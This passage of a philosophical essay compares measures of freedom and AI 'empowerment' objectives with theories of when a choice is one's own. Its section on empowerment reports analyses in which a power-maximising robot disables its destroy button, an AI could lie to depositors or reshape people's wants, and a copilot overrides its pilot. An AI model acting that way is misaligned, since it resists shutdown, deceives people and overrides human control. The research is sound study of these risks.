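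### Repairs by preference and by diversity

An option may be worth keeping because a person doesn't yet know what she will want. David Kreps worked this out in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). His person picks a menu now and an option from it later. Under his axioms, she values a menu *M* as if by the formula

V(*M*) = Σ p(*s*) × max u(*x*, *s*)

where *s* runs over the tastes she might have later, p(*s*) is the probability of each, and the maximum is over the options *x* on the menu.

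Suppose firm A is safe, and the client thinks there is an even chance that she will stay ambitious and keep her original utilities of 10, 6 and 3 for A, B and C. Otherwise she will want regular hours, and her utilities will be 4, 8 and 3. The full menu is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, while A alone or B alone is worth 7. Removing C doesn't lower the menu's value, because she wouldn't take C in either case, and adding a second floor at firm B doesn't raise it. The formula therefore avoids both objections to counting.

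Kreps's formula needs a list of the tastes she might have, and it gives no value to an option she is sure to refuse. If she is certain to stay ambitious, the adviser can withdraw every offer except A and the menu is still worth 10. Kreps wanted a theory of why people pay for flexibility, and this is no fault in such a theory, but it is a serious fault in a measure of freedom. Sen pointed out that a person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. Kreps's formula gives no value to the option to eat if that person is sure to fast. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu suggested taking account of the preferences that a reasonable person in the same position might have, whether or not the person choosing has them. That gives value to the option to eat, but someone then has to decide which preferences are reasonable.

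In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe measured how different the options are from one another by giving each attribute a weight. They defined the diversity of a set as the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its members has. Suppose ambitious projects have weight 3, regular hours have weight 3, and being one particular job rather than another has weight 1. A and B2 then score 4 each on their own. Independence rightly fails when B3 is added to each, because A and B3 together score 8, while B2 and B3 score only 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, since regular hours count once.

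But a job that exposes her to dangerous fumes also has an attribute that the others lack. That attribute counts as extra freedom unless whoever sets the weights gives it a weight of zero, so the measurement again depends on judgements of value. The formula is a special case of Kreps's, since each attribute can be treated as a taste she might turn out to have, which any option with that attribute fully satisfies. Both repairs therefore depend on a list of what she might care about, and an adviser who changes what she cares about could also change the measurement.

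### Empowerment

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster made a maxim of keeping options open, which *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, gave a similar idea a formula. They were looking for a measure of control that would apply to any body with any senses, so that designers wouldn't have to invent a new utility function for each case. An agent's *empowerment* is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its actions can carry into its future situation:

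E = max I(*X*;*Y*)

Here *X* is the agent's action, *Y* is its later situation, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, splits the quantity into two parts:

I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*X*)

The first part is the variety of possible outcomes. The second is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows the action.

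If the client can reliably get any of the three jobs by accepting it, the maximum comes from choosing each with probability one third. The variety is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and no uncertainty remains, so her empowerment is 1.58 bits. In case 4, everything she can do ends in job B, so her empowerment is 0. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the general rule that an agent has no empowerment when all its actions lead to the same next state. Unreliable options add less empowerment. With two offers and a clerk who mixes up acceptances one time in ten, the variety is 1 bit and the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so her empowerment is 0.53 bits.

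These figures assume that she must take a job. If she can also turn down every offer, she starts with four outcomes, or 2 bits. Case 4 then leaves her 1 bit, for the choice between B and no job, which is the same amount a robber leaves her by demanding her money or her life.

The probabilities in the formula don't predict what she will do. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, stresses that the measure covers only how an agent *could* affect the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) keeps this feature in a version for someone who acts repeatedly and sees the results as she goes. Over *T* steps with *n* possible actions at each, her score is at most *T* log₂ *n*. A client with three possible actions each month could score up to 19 bits over a year.

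When actions are reliable, empowerment is the logarithm of Pattanaik and Xu's count, so Sen's objection applies to it too. Three dreadful jobs give 1.58 bits, the same as three good ones. How empowerment treats near-duplicates depends on which differences between future states the modeller decides to record, as with Nehring and Puppe's attributes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes that decision explicit with a "sensor", which selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If the sensor records the firm but not the floor, B2 and B3 count as one outcome.

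Of the five advisers, only the one who lets the offers lapse affects the client's empowerment. The honest adviser, the liar and the selective truth-teller change which job she takes, but she could still take any of the three, so she keeps her 1.58 bits. She also keeps them in case 5, because her wants don't appear in the formula. The true condition of firm A doesn't appear in it either. Even if the firm has only an even chance of lasting, an observer who later finds her out of work can infer that she chose A, so her action carries as much information as before.

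Empowerment counts options that someone has hidden from a person, though these are hardly real alternatives. This is a problem even if empowerment is meant to cover only the presence of alternatives, with deceit and altered wants left to the other half of genuine choice. Suppose the liar tells her that firm A has withdrawn its offer. She could still get the job by writing to accept it, so her empowerment remains 1.58 bits, though she has no reason to write. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, gives a more extreme example. Some fairly short string of characters, typed into a computer today, would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive calculation of empowerment would treat that money as already within our reach.

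### Helpers that keep options open

Despite these gaps, a measure that ignores wants appeals to people building machines to help someone whose goals the machine doesn't know. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained simulated helpers to give another agent, the leader, more choice. The researchers tried three measures of choice: the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps, the entropy of where it will be after those steps, and the entropy of its next action.

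In one small grid world, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to stand on the switch without any information about the apple. In another grid world, the apple lay at the end of a narrow tunnel. The helper got out of the way when its planning horizon was long enough, but with a shorter one it blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few places to go next once inside the tunnel. In a game of tag, helpers that protected the leader's choice did better than helpers trained directly on the leader's success.

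Both entropy measures use the probabilities with which the leader actually acts, which gives odd results when the leader is a person. Suppose the client has all three offers and is 90 per cent likely to take A and 5 per cent likely to take each of the others. Her entropy is 0.57 bits. If she couldn't make up her mind and chose each offer with equal probability, it would be 1.58 bits. A helper able to influence her could therefore raise her score by making her indecisive. Counting reachable states avoids this problem, but Franzmeyer and colleagues found the count impractical for large worlds.

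Cannell (2022) argued in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that a safe AI need not learn a detailed model of human values, because it "simply needs to empower us". He reasoned that people will usually need health, knowledge, wealth and influence to get whatever they want in the long run. People's values also change, so errors in a model of them would grow over time, while power would remain useful.

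Franzmeyer's team cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that supports part of this. It shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible goals favour the action that keeps more options open. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular person's goals do, and keeping options open is different from using them. When the client accepts job B, her options fall from three to one. A helper designed only to maximise her options over the next week would try to stop her from accepting any job.

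One of Cannell's readers pointed to a similar result in an experiment. Du and colleagues (2020) built an automatic copilot for a video game about landing a spacecraft. When they gave the pilot's empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground. The reader also mentioned protesters who have themselves tied to trees. Cannell replied that the landing game was too short. If fuel were limited and the crew had years of work ahead on the surface, landing safely would give them the most options. He would presumably say that a job likewise brings the client money and experience, which open up further choices.

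That answer works well for a young woman choosing a career but poorly for a woman of ninety who wants to spend her savings on a party. Cannell accepts that empowerment covers only long-term wants and that an AI would have to learn short-term ones directly, which is why his title says "almost". The same reader objected that nobody knows where to put the boundary between them. If the horizon is too short, the craft hovers, and if it is too long, the helper never lets anyone spend money.

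Another reader imagined an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday, or brainwashing her into wanting power, so that she gathered more for herself from Tuesday on. The reader couldn't see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell answered that a machine more capable than people would find it easier to create the wealth itself. But this answer gives no protection when changing the person is easier. He also expects such an AI to eventually change some aspects of people's minds, and thinks most of these changes would be in their long-term interest.

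### Scoring goals instead of outcomes

Mitelut and his co-authors wanted a measure that takes account of what options are worth. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, they define a person's agency at time *t* as a sum over the goals available to her:

F(*t*) = Σ f(*g*, *t*)

The function f scores each goal *g* by how much it would contribute to a person's long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. The measure includes only goals that promote well-being, which deals with Sen's objection by excluding the gruesome options from the start.

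They noticed that a plain sum would let a large gain on one goal make up for the complete loss of another. They therefore multiply each new score that has fallen by a penalty factor ζ, then add up all the scores to evaluate the action. According to Mitelut's summary of the paper, one can set ζ so that no loss of options is allowed.

But the penalty has no effect on the losses it was meant to prevent. Suppose A, B and C score 8, 6 and 3 for the client, 17 in total. The adviser makes A and C lapse and persuades firm B to improve its offer, which raises B's score to 20. A and C now score 0, and multiplying 0 by any ζ gives 0, so the total rises from 17 to 20. A negative ζ makes things worse. With ζ = −5, reducing A's score from 8 to 2 makes A contribute −10, whereas destroying the offer completely makes it contribute 0, so the adviser would do better to destroy it. Subtracting a penalty for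 the amount lost would solve this. At 2 points for every point lost, the adviser's total would be 20 − 2 × (8 + 3) = −2.

Even with that correction, the definition doesn't specify what f is, how large the penalty is or which goals belong on the list. Listing B2 and B3 as separate goals would count regular hours twice. Whether case 5 reduces the client's agency depends entirely on f. If f tracks her well-being and not her wants, the adviser can change her wants for months without lowering the sum. Mitelut and his co-authors also insist on keeping agency separate from reward, but their final formula adds the two together, so a large enough reward can outweigh a loss of agency.

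### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, specify much more. They consider every goal on a broad list of those a person might have, and estimate the probability V(*g*) that she would achieve goal *g* if she had it. Her power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ V(*g*)^ζ

where ζ is now a number greater than 1, usually 2, which gives extra weight to reliable options. Two goals that she can achieve for certain give a sum of 2, while four that she can achieve half the time give only 4 × 0.25 = 1. If she can choose among *k* goals and be certain of success, her power is log₂ *k*, the same as her empowerment.

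Power and empowerment differ when the outcomes of choices are less certain. Suppose the client can end up in a lasting job at A, in job B, in job C, or out of work after A fails, and that each of these is a possible goal. If A is certain to last, the sum is 3, and her power and empowerment are both 1.58 bits. If A has an even chance of lasting, a lasting job there and being out of work after A fails are each achievable with probability 0.5. The sum is then 0.5² + 0.5² + 1² + 1² = 2.5, so her power falls to 1.32 bits, while her empowerment stays at 1.58.

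The measure also accounts for mistakes. Suppose she is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. She has 1.06 bits of power with 3 options and a maximum of 1.47 with 9. With 30 she has only 0.98, because she so often picks the wrong one. Empowerment would keep rising with the number of options, to 4.9 bits at 30.

In a second paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived counting. One axiom is that only the probabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. Another is that the power from independent choices adds up, so choosing among three jobs and between two flats gives log₂ 3 + log₂ 2 = 2.58 bits. The axioms fix the form of the sum and the logarithm but not the value of ζ or the list of goals. Treating all goals alike brings back Sen's objection,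 since the ability to reach a dreadful goal counts as much as the ability to reach a good one. When success is certain, the formula gives the logarithm of the number of goals the person can achieve, which is the logarithm of Nehring and Puppe's measure with equal weights. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient choice of goals, or of how finely to describe the world, could lead a system into wishful thinking.

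Because V(*g*) depends on how she would behave, some lies lower her measured power. If the liar says that firm A has withdrawn its offer, she won't write to accept it even if it is the job she wants. That goal no longer counts, so her power falls from 1.58 bits to 1. But in case 2 he says only that the firm is shaky. If her goal were a lasting job at A, she would still try for it because no other offer could give her that, so her power doesn't change. It doesn't change in case 5 either. The formula uses the goals she might have rather than the ones she has, because Heitzig and Potham doubt that a machine could reliably identify people's real goals.

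They intend the measure as an objective for AI systems that deal with many people, so they also have to combine different people's power. In the 2025 version, a person whose sum is *X* contributes −1/*X* to the total. If someone with two certain options loses one, she has no choice left, and her contribution falls from −1/2 to −1. Another person who already has two such options would gain less than 1/2, however many more he gets, so his gain can't make up for her loss.

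Heitzig and Potham tested a simulated robot with this objective in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a person and the square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way, without knowing which square she wanted. Their mathematical analysis of simple cases also predicts less welcome behaviour. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because a destroyed robot could never help anyone again.

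Such a robot might also give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make their goals harder to achieve. In a bank run, for example, depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect everyone else to do the same. A robot that falsely told each depositor that the others were staying calm could save the bank and leave them all with more power by this measure. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this would be undesirable. They suggest that designers who want to discourage it add a separate penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

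## When a choice is a person's own

Measures of choice describe the options a person has, and most leave out why she picks one. An addict with money and a free afternoon has many options, but whether his choice to buy heroin is his own depends on his motive. Some philosophers judge a motive by how it fits with the person's other wants, and others by where it came from or by what the person would think of it after long reflection.

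### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), started from the fact that people have wants about their own wants. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt called the want that moves a person to act their *will*, and he called wanting a particular want to be one's will a *second-order volition*. Some wants about wants are not second-order volitions. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

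Frankfurt compared three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he always takes the drug. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt held that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have resisted, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

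Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, a teaching page, restates these terms as numbered definitions, and it takes little more to put the test into symbols. Let *M* be the set of a person's motives, *m*\* the one that moves her, and W(*m*) how much she wants to be moved by motive *m*. Her choice is her own if

W(*m*\*) ≥ W(*m*) for every *m* in *M*

The willing addict passes this test and the unwilling addict fails it. The wanton also fails, because he has no W. For a free will, Frankfurt also required that a person could have had a different will if she had wanted one. In a causal model, this means that an intervention on W would change *m*\*. The willing addict fails this stronger test, because his desire for the drug would move him to act whatever he thought of it.

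Anyone applying either version has to supply W and identify *m*\*. Behaviour is a poor guide to W, because the willing and the unwilling addict both take the same drug. *m*\* is also hard to identify when two motives favour the same act. A man who visits his rich aunt out of both affection and greed may not know which motive made him go.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a person might care as little about her second-order volitions as the wanton does about his cravings. If a want becomes hers only when a higher-order want backs it, the higher-order want seems to need backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had foreseen this and answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question. Watson found it arbitrary to rule out that question. A mathematician could stop the regress with a fixed point, a ranking of motives that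 ranks itself highest. But a fanatic who approves of his fanaticism, and of that approval, also has such a ranking.

Watson proposed separating what a person wants from what she values, meaning what she judges worth doing when she is calm and not deceiving herself. This takes two utility functions, one that predicts what she does and one that ranks her options by worth. Her choice is her own when she takes the option ranked highest by worth, and takes it because of that ranking. The definition doesn't need a hierarchy of higher-order wants, but applying it requires finding out what she values. Watson admitted that it is hard to tell wanting from valuing by watching behaviour, and that a strong desire can bias a person's judgement while it lasts.

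Both tests depend only on the person's present state of mind, so anyone who can change one of her wants can also try to change her opinion of it. Frankfurt accepted this. He wrote that if someone deliberately turns a man into a willing addict, both of them may be fully responsible when the man takes the drug. That may be right about blame, but it doesn't explain why people feel that the craving is less the man's own than if he had acquired it by himself.

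### Where the want came from

John Christman made a want's history part of the test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a want is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may inhibit it.

Let *h* be the history of a person's want *w*, and let R(*w*, *h*) equal 1 if she would reject the want after learning that history and reflecting properly, and 0 otherwise. The want is hers if R(*w*, *h*) = 0. Unlike Frankfurt's and Watson's tests, this one depends on how the want arose. Computing R requires a model of how she would react to the history and a list of the things that inhibit reflection. Hypnosis and exhaustion clearly belong on the list. But suppose a cult has taught a woman that doubt is a sin, and she doesn't mind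 when she learns how it recruited her. She fails the test only if "being taught that doubt is a sin" is on the list, and whoever puts it there has already decided that such teaching undermines ownership.

The test can also be too strict. A pianist may learn that her mother started her on lessons only to keep her away from a boy. She might be furious and still love music. Christman dealt with such cases in *The Politics of Persons* (2009) by asking whether a person who knew the history would feel alienated from the want itself.

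Jon Elster, a social theorist, studied one kind of suspicious history in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. An *adaptive preference* is a want that has shifted in this way, without the person's noticing, to fit what she can get. Let u(*x* | *S*) be how strongly she wants *x* when *S* is the set of options open to her. Her preference between A and B is adaptive if

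u(A | {A, B}) > u(B | {A, B}) but u(A | {B}) < u(B | {B})

and if the change happened behind her back. Elster excluded people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as a Stoic does. He also excluded learning. A farmer's son who has to move to the city may discover that he really does prefer it. Elster suggested that learning tends to last, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the lost option returns, so an experimenter could restore the option and watch. He added that a person who is free to do otherwise, and knows it, can't have acquired her want merely because she had no alternative.

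The formula needs evidence about what she would want with other options, and about whether she noticed the change. Reversal is also an unreliable sign after a long time, because a woman whose family kept her out of school may still not want to go when she is offered a place at fifty. An adviser can also use adaptive preferences to evade any measure of choice based on his client's wants, by letting two offers lapse and waiting until she decides that she never wanted them.

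### What she would want after full thought

A third approach counts a want as a person's own if she would still endorse it after unlimited time to think, in good conditions and with all the relevant facts, regardless of how the want arose. Byrnes considers a related definition in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Under this definition, influence is counsel if it moves a person towards the conclusions that an idealised copy of her would reach, and manipulation if it moves her away from them. He thinks the idea is worth considering, but he doesn't know how anyone could train a machine to have such an abstract aim.

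This definition becomes exact once someone specifies a starting point (her present wants and beliefs) and a procedure for reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that this approach gives a single answer. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), he argued that there are many ways to idealise a person, that they may lead to conflicting values, and that there may be no further fact about her that makes one of them authoritative. She may have to decide for herself which one to trust.

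A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose the client puts a weight of 0.6 on ambition, and would choose firm A whenever the weight is above 0.5. An eloquent case for ambition moves her weight halfway to 1, and an equally eloquent case for regular hours moves it halfway to 0. If she hears the case for ambition first, her weight goes from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 0.4, and she chooses B. In the other order it goes from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0.65, and she chooses A. Even unlimited time wouldn't settle her choice, because if she kept considering the two cases in turn, her weight would end up swinging between about one third and two thirds.

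Real people don't change their minds by such simple rules, and on many questions they may converge whatever the order. They are most likely to converge on matters of fact, since anyone who investigates firm A for long enough, by whatever route, should find out whether it is in trouble. There is less reason to expect convergence on questions such as how much a career matters compared with a free evening.

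### From manipulation to ordinary causes

All these tests face an argument by Derk Pereboom, first in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and in revised form in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014). *Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. *Compatibilists* hold that people can act freely and responsibly even if determinism is true. Pereboom describes four versions of a murder, in each of which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

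1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes him reason selfishly enough to decide on the murder.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and this leads to the murder.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

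In every version Plum acts on a want that he wants to act on. He acts in character, no irresistible urge drives him, and he would have refrained if he had seen strong enough reasons to. He therefore meets the usual compatibilist conditions. The argument then runs:

- *Premise 1.* Plum is not responsible in the first version.
- *Premise 2.* Nothing that changes from one version to the next makes a difference to his responsibility.
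- *Conclusion.* Plum is not responsible in the fourth version, and if determinism is true, neither is anyone else.

Pereboom means the kind of responsibility that makes a person deserve blame. If we replace "he is responsible" with "the choice was his own", the same argument challenges any definition of ownership that a person could satisfy in a deterministic world.

Michael McKenna attacked the first premise in 2008 by proposing to start from the fourth version, where it isn't obvious that an ordinary man who plans a murder escapes responsibility. If none of the differences between the versions matters, it isn't obvious in the first version either. Premise 2 allows people to reason in both directions, so the dispute depends on whether they trust their judgment about the first version or the fourth more. Other compatibilists accept that the first Plum isn't responsible but deny that he meets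 their conditions, because a man whom neuroscientists control from moment to moment hardly acts at all. Pereboom's 2001 version did involve such control, and he answers them with the single press of a button.

Pereboom accepts the conclusion. He rejects the idea that people deserve blame but still supports protecting the public and reforming offenders, neither of which depends on anyone deserving blame. Some believers in free will also accept that Plum isn't responsible in a deterministic world, but they argue that our world isn't deterministic.

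Many readers will suspect that the difference is that the neuroscientists use Plum for their own purposes. Pereboom answers by replacing them with a machine that formed by chance and does the same things to Plum's brain. Plum seems no more responsible than before. This is a good answer about responsibility, and probably about ownership, since a motive doesn't become more Plum's own just because nobody meant to give it to him. It doesn't apply to usurpation, which requires a usurper. The neuroscientists may have taken over Plum's choice, but the machine is no more a usurper than the boulder that crushes firm A.

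### Several futures at one level

The fourth version is troubling because determinism seems to leave Plum only one thing he can do. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2011) argues that this worry confuses two levels of description. Physics describes the exact state of every particle. Psychology describes an *agent-level state*, which covers the person and her visible surroundings and leaves out the microscopic detail, much as temperature does. Each physical state fixes one agent-level state, but many physical states can correspond to the same agent-level state.

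Suppose there are only four possible histories of the world, each lasting from Monday to Tuesday:

| History | Physical state on Monday | Agent-level state on Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | Weighing all three offers | She takes A |
| 2 | p₂ | Weighing all three offers | She takes A |
| 3 | p₃ | Weighing all three offers | She takes B |
| 4 | p₄ | Only B is left | She takes B |

The physics is deterministic, because each physical state on Monday has exactly one continuation. But p₁, p₂ and p₃ all correspond to the same agent-level state, which leads to A in some histories and to B in others. List defines an action as possible for an agent at a given time if some possible agent-level history agrees with the actual one up to that time and includes the action afterwards. By this definition, the client in history 3 takes B but could have taken A, while in history 4 she could not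 have taken A.

Critics reply that in history 3 the world was in state p₃, from which A never follows. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2020) builds a probabilistic model from assumptions List accepts and derives from it that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the agent level. *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will* also finds that List's model doesn't satisfactorily allow the agent to do otherwise.

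List replies that "can" always means "can in view of something", an idea he takes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. A traveller may be able to fly to Paris in view of the timetable but not in view of her bank balance. When people say that Brutus could have spared Caesar, List thinks they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the state of every particle in Rome. He adds that decision theory and psychology explain behaviour by assuming that people have several options. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he argues from this that free will is as real as anything else science can't do without.

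The need to define usurpation is a further reason to prefer the agent level. If we count only what the exact physical state allows as an option, the client has one option in all four histories, and an adviser who lets two offers lapse takes no options from her. The agent level preserves the difference between histories 3 and 4, but the modeller must choose the right level of detail. If the model leaves out whether the offers are still open, all four states on Monday merge into one, and the client in history 4 counts as able to take a job that no longer exists.

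A person can have alternatives without her choice being her own. If the same agent-level state could have led to A or B, taking B looks like a fluke. In reply, List separates what a person can do from what she can endorse. Martin Luther could have taken back his criticism of the Church, but only standing by it fitted his convictions. This reply is reasonable, but it means List's account needs a test of endorsement from outside the account.

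It does suggest a difference between the first Plum and the fourth. A button press that guarantees a murder is a visible event, so once the agent-level state includes it, Plum has only one future. In the fourth version, nothing visible guarantees the murder. But this difference is fragile, because the neuroscientists could get the same result by moving a few molecules when Plum was a baby.

### Feeling in control, and being predictable

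List concedes that people would have no alternatives if their psychology were fully deterministic, though he sees little sign that it is. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* takes the possibility seriously and asks whether people still have causal agency if a machine can predict most of what they do. Part of the worry is that the machine might predict a person's decision before she is aware of it, while she still feels that the decision is hers.

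That feeling is separate from control. According to the *comparator theory*, which the same paper describes, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares the prediction with what the senses report. If they match, the person feels that she caused the result. According to another theory, *apparent mental causation*, she compares the result with what she consciously intended. Either comparison can go wrong. In an experiment published in 1999, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people steer one cursor around a screen full of small pictures. One of them was secretly an assistant, who forced some of the stops. When the assistant forced a stop on a picture of a swan, the other person was more likely to say that she had meant to stop there if she had heard the word "swan" just beforehand.

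Actual control depends on what would happen under an intervention. A passenger controls the lift doors if pressing the button makes them close sooner. If the button is disconnected and the doors happen to close a second after she presses it, she doesn't control them, even though she feels that she does.

The best-known evidence that brain activity can reveal a choice before the chooser knows of it comes from *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008). Participants lay in a scanner and pressed a left or a right button whenever they felt the urge. Letters on a screen changed every half second, and participants reported which letter they had seen when they decided. A program trained on patterns of activity at the very front of the brain could predict the button 7 seconds before the decision. Because the scanner measures blood flow, which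 lags behind neural activity, the team estimated that the true lead was up to 10 seconds.

The predictions were not very accurate. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports 55 to 60 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Even at 60 per cent, a prediction provides only about 0.03 of the 1 bit of information needed to specify the choice. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and twelve students, one of whom they excluded from the analysis. They reached at most 57 per cent accuracy, starting about 7.5 seconds ahead. The replication succeeded, but it came from the same laboratory.

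Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska pointed out in 2012 that people are bad at choosing at random. If someone tends to alternate, a lingering trace of her last choice in the brain will predict the next one. They found that previous choices alone predicted about as well as brain scans. In response, *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) reported that the signals fit the coming choice better than the last one.

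Even if the signals do concern the coming choice, they may show only a slight leaning. In a 2008 press release published by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, the team said it didn't know where the final decision is made or whether a person can still reverse it. Some of the same researchers later studied a different signal, the slow rise in electrical activity that precedes a movement, and found in 2016 that people could still cancel the movement until about a fifth of a second before it began.

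The task also leaves out most of what matters for ownership. *Action fluency and conscious intention* gives four features that help make an action voluntary: the person is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, nothing outside immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Participants had no reason to prefer one button to the other, so they had no motive to own or disown. In a 2019 study, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with real decisions about donating to charities. The slow rise appeared before the arbitrary choices and was largely absent before the real ones.

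Even perfect prediction would threaten ownership only if a person's own choices had to be unpredictable, and the tests above imply nearly the opposite. If someone's acts follow from her values, anyone who knows those values can easily predict what she will do. Watson remarked that only God, traditionally conceived, is a free agent without qualification, because his judgement alone moves him. Byrnes, however, thinks that prediction undermines agency as people ordinarily conceive it, because he takes the everyday idea to presuppose a will without causes. If the physicist Seth Lloyd is right that deciders can't in general predict their own decisions, a predictable choice need not feel settled in advance to the person making it.

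A better question is whether the prediction depends on the person's reasons. If a friend predicts that the client will take A because she loves ambitious projects, both his prediction and her choice should change when A cancels its projects. If she would still take A, something other than her reasons is moving her. A prediction does no harm if nobody uses it, but it becomes dangerous when someone knows how she would respond to each remark he might make and picks the one that gets him the result he wants.

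### Applying the tests to three advisers

The adviser who steers a client by choosing which truths to tell does that. The table compares him with the honest adviser and with an adviser who spends months changing what the client wants from work.

| Is the choice her own? | Case 1: honest advice | Case 3: selected truths | Case 5: changed wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she also wants to be moved by her new wants |
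| Watson | Yes | Yes | Yes, if her values changed too |
| Christman | Yes | Yes | Depends on how she takes the news |
| Elster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Idealised reflection | Yes | No | Depends on the starting point and the route |

A choice based on selected truths passes the first four tests because those tests concern motives. The client takes B because she wants a job that will last, which she has wanted all along and doesn't mind wanting, but the adviser has distorted her beliefs. Her choice fails the test of idealised reflection because she prefers A again once she has the missing facts about the new investor. When the advice is honest, learning the facts behind it doesn't reverse her choice, since A really is in trouble. The choice based on selected truths would also fail Christman's test if we extended it from wants to beliefs, because she would surely drop her gloomy view of the firm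 on learning how the adviser had produced it.

Elster's test doesn't apply to the changed wants, because all three offers stayed open and the client knew it. Idealised reflection gives no single answer, since her old wants favour A, her new ones favour B, and the result may depend on which she starts from.

The remaining test, Christman's, depends on how she would feel if she learned about the adviser's campaign. She might be horrified and find that the ambitious projects appeal to her again. Or she might think the campaign was shabby, but like being home for dinner and not want to change back. In that case her new want is her own by this test, even if the adviser was working for a commission the whole time.

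## Taking over a choice by force, deceit or control of the options

Tests of ownership examine the motives of the person choosing, but whether somebody took over her choice also depends on what he did. He can threaten her, lie to her, pick which truths she hears, or remove her other options, all without changing what she basically wants from work.

### Threats and offers

None of the five advisers makes a threat, so suppose a sixth does. The client values offer A at 8, B at 6 and C at 3. The adviser tells her that if she takes any job except B, he will spread a rumour that leaves her worse off by 3. A is now worth 5 and C is worth 0, so she takes B. Suppose another adviser instead promises her a bonus worth 3 if she takes B. The offers are then worth 8, 9 and 3, and she takes B again. Each offer is worth 3 more with the bonus than under the threat, so in terms of expected utility she faces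 the same decision both times, even though the first adviser coerced her and the second made her a better offer.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what we compare it with. On the philosopher Robert Nozick's account, which *Coercive Wage Offers* treats as exemplary, one person coerces another by proposing to change the consequences of the other's actions. A threat makes refusal worse than some baseline, while an offer makes acceptance better. Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, explains Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be but doesn't threaten them. Frankfurt proposed using as the baseline what would happen if the person making the proposal were absent. Without the merchant the customers would have no goods at all,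 so he is making an offer even at the higher price.

Subtraction, which resembles the no-intervention baseline, has trouble with a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee. If we subtract Smith, there is no television watching to upset Jones, so the proposal looks like a threat. Compared with a normal evening, when Smith watches television, it is an offer. Alan Wertheimer and others used a moral baseline, which depends on what each party is entitled to. Smith may watch what he likes in his own home, so on that baseline his proposal is not a threat. Wertheimer also thought that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on why we are asking.

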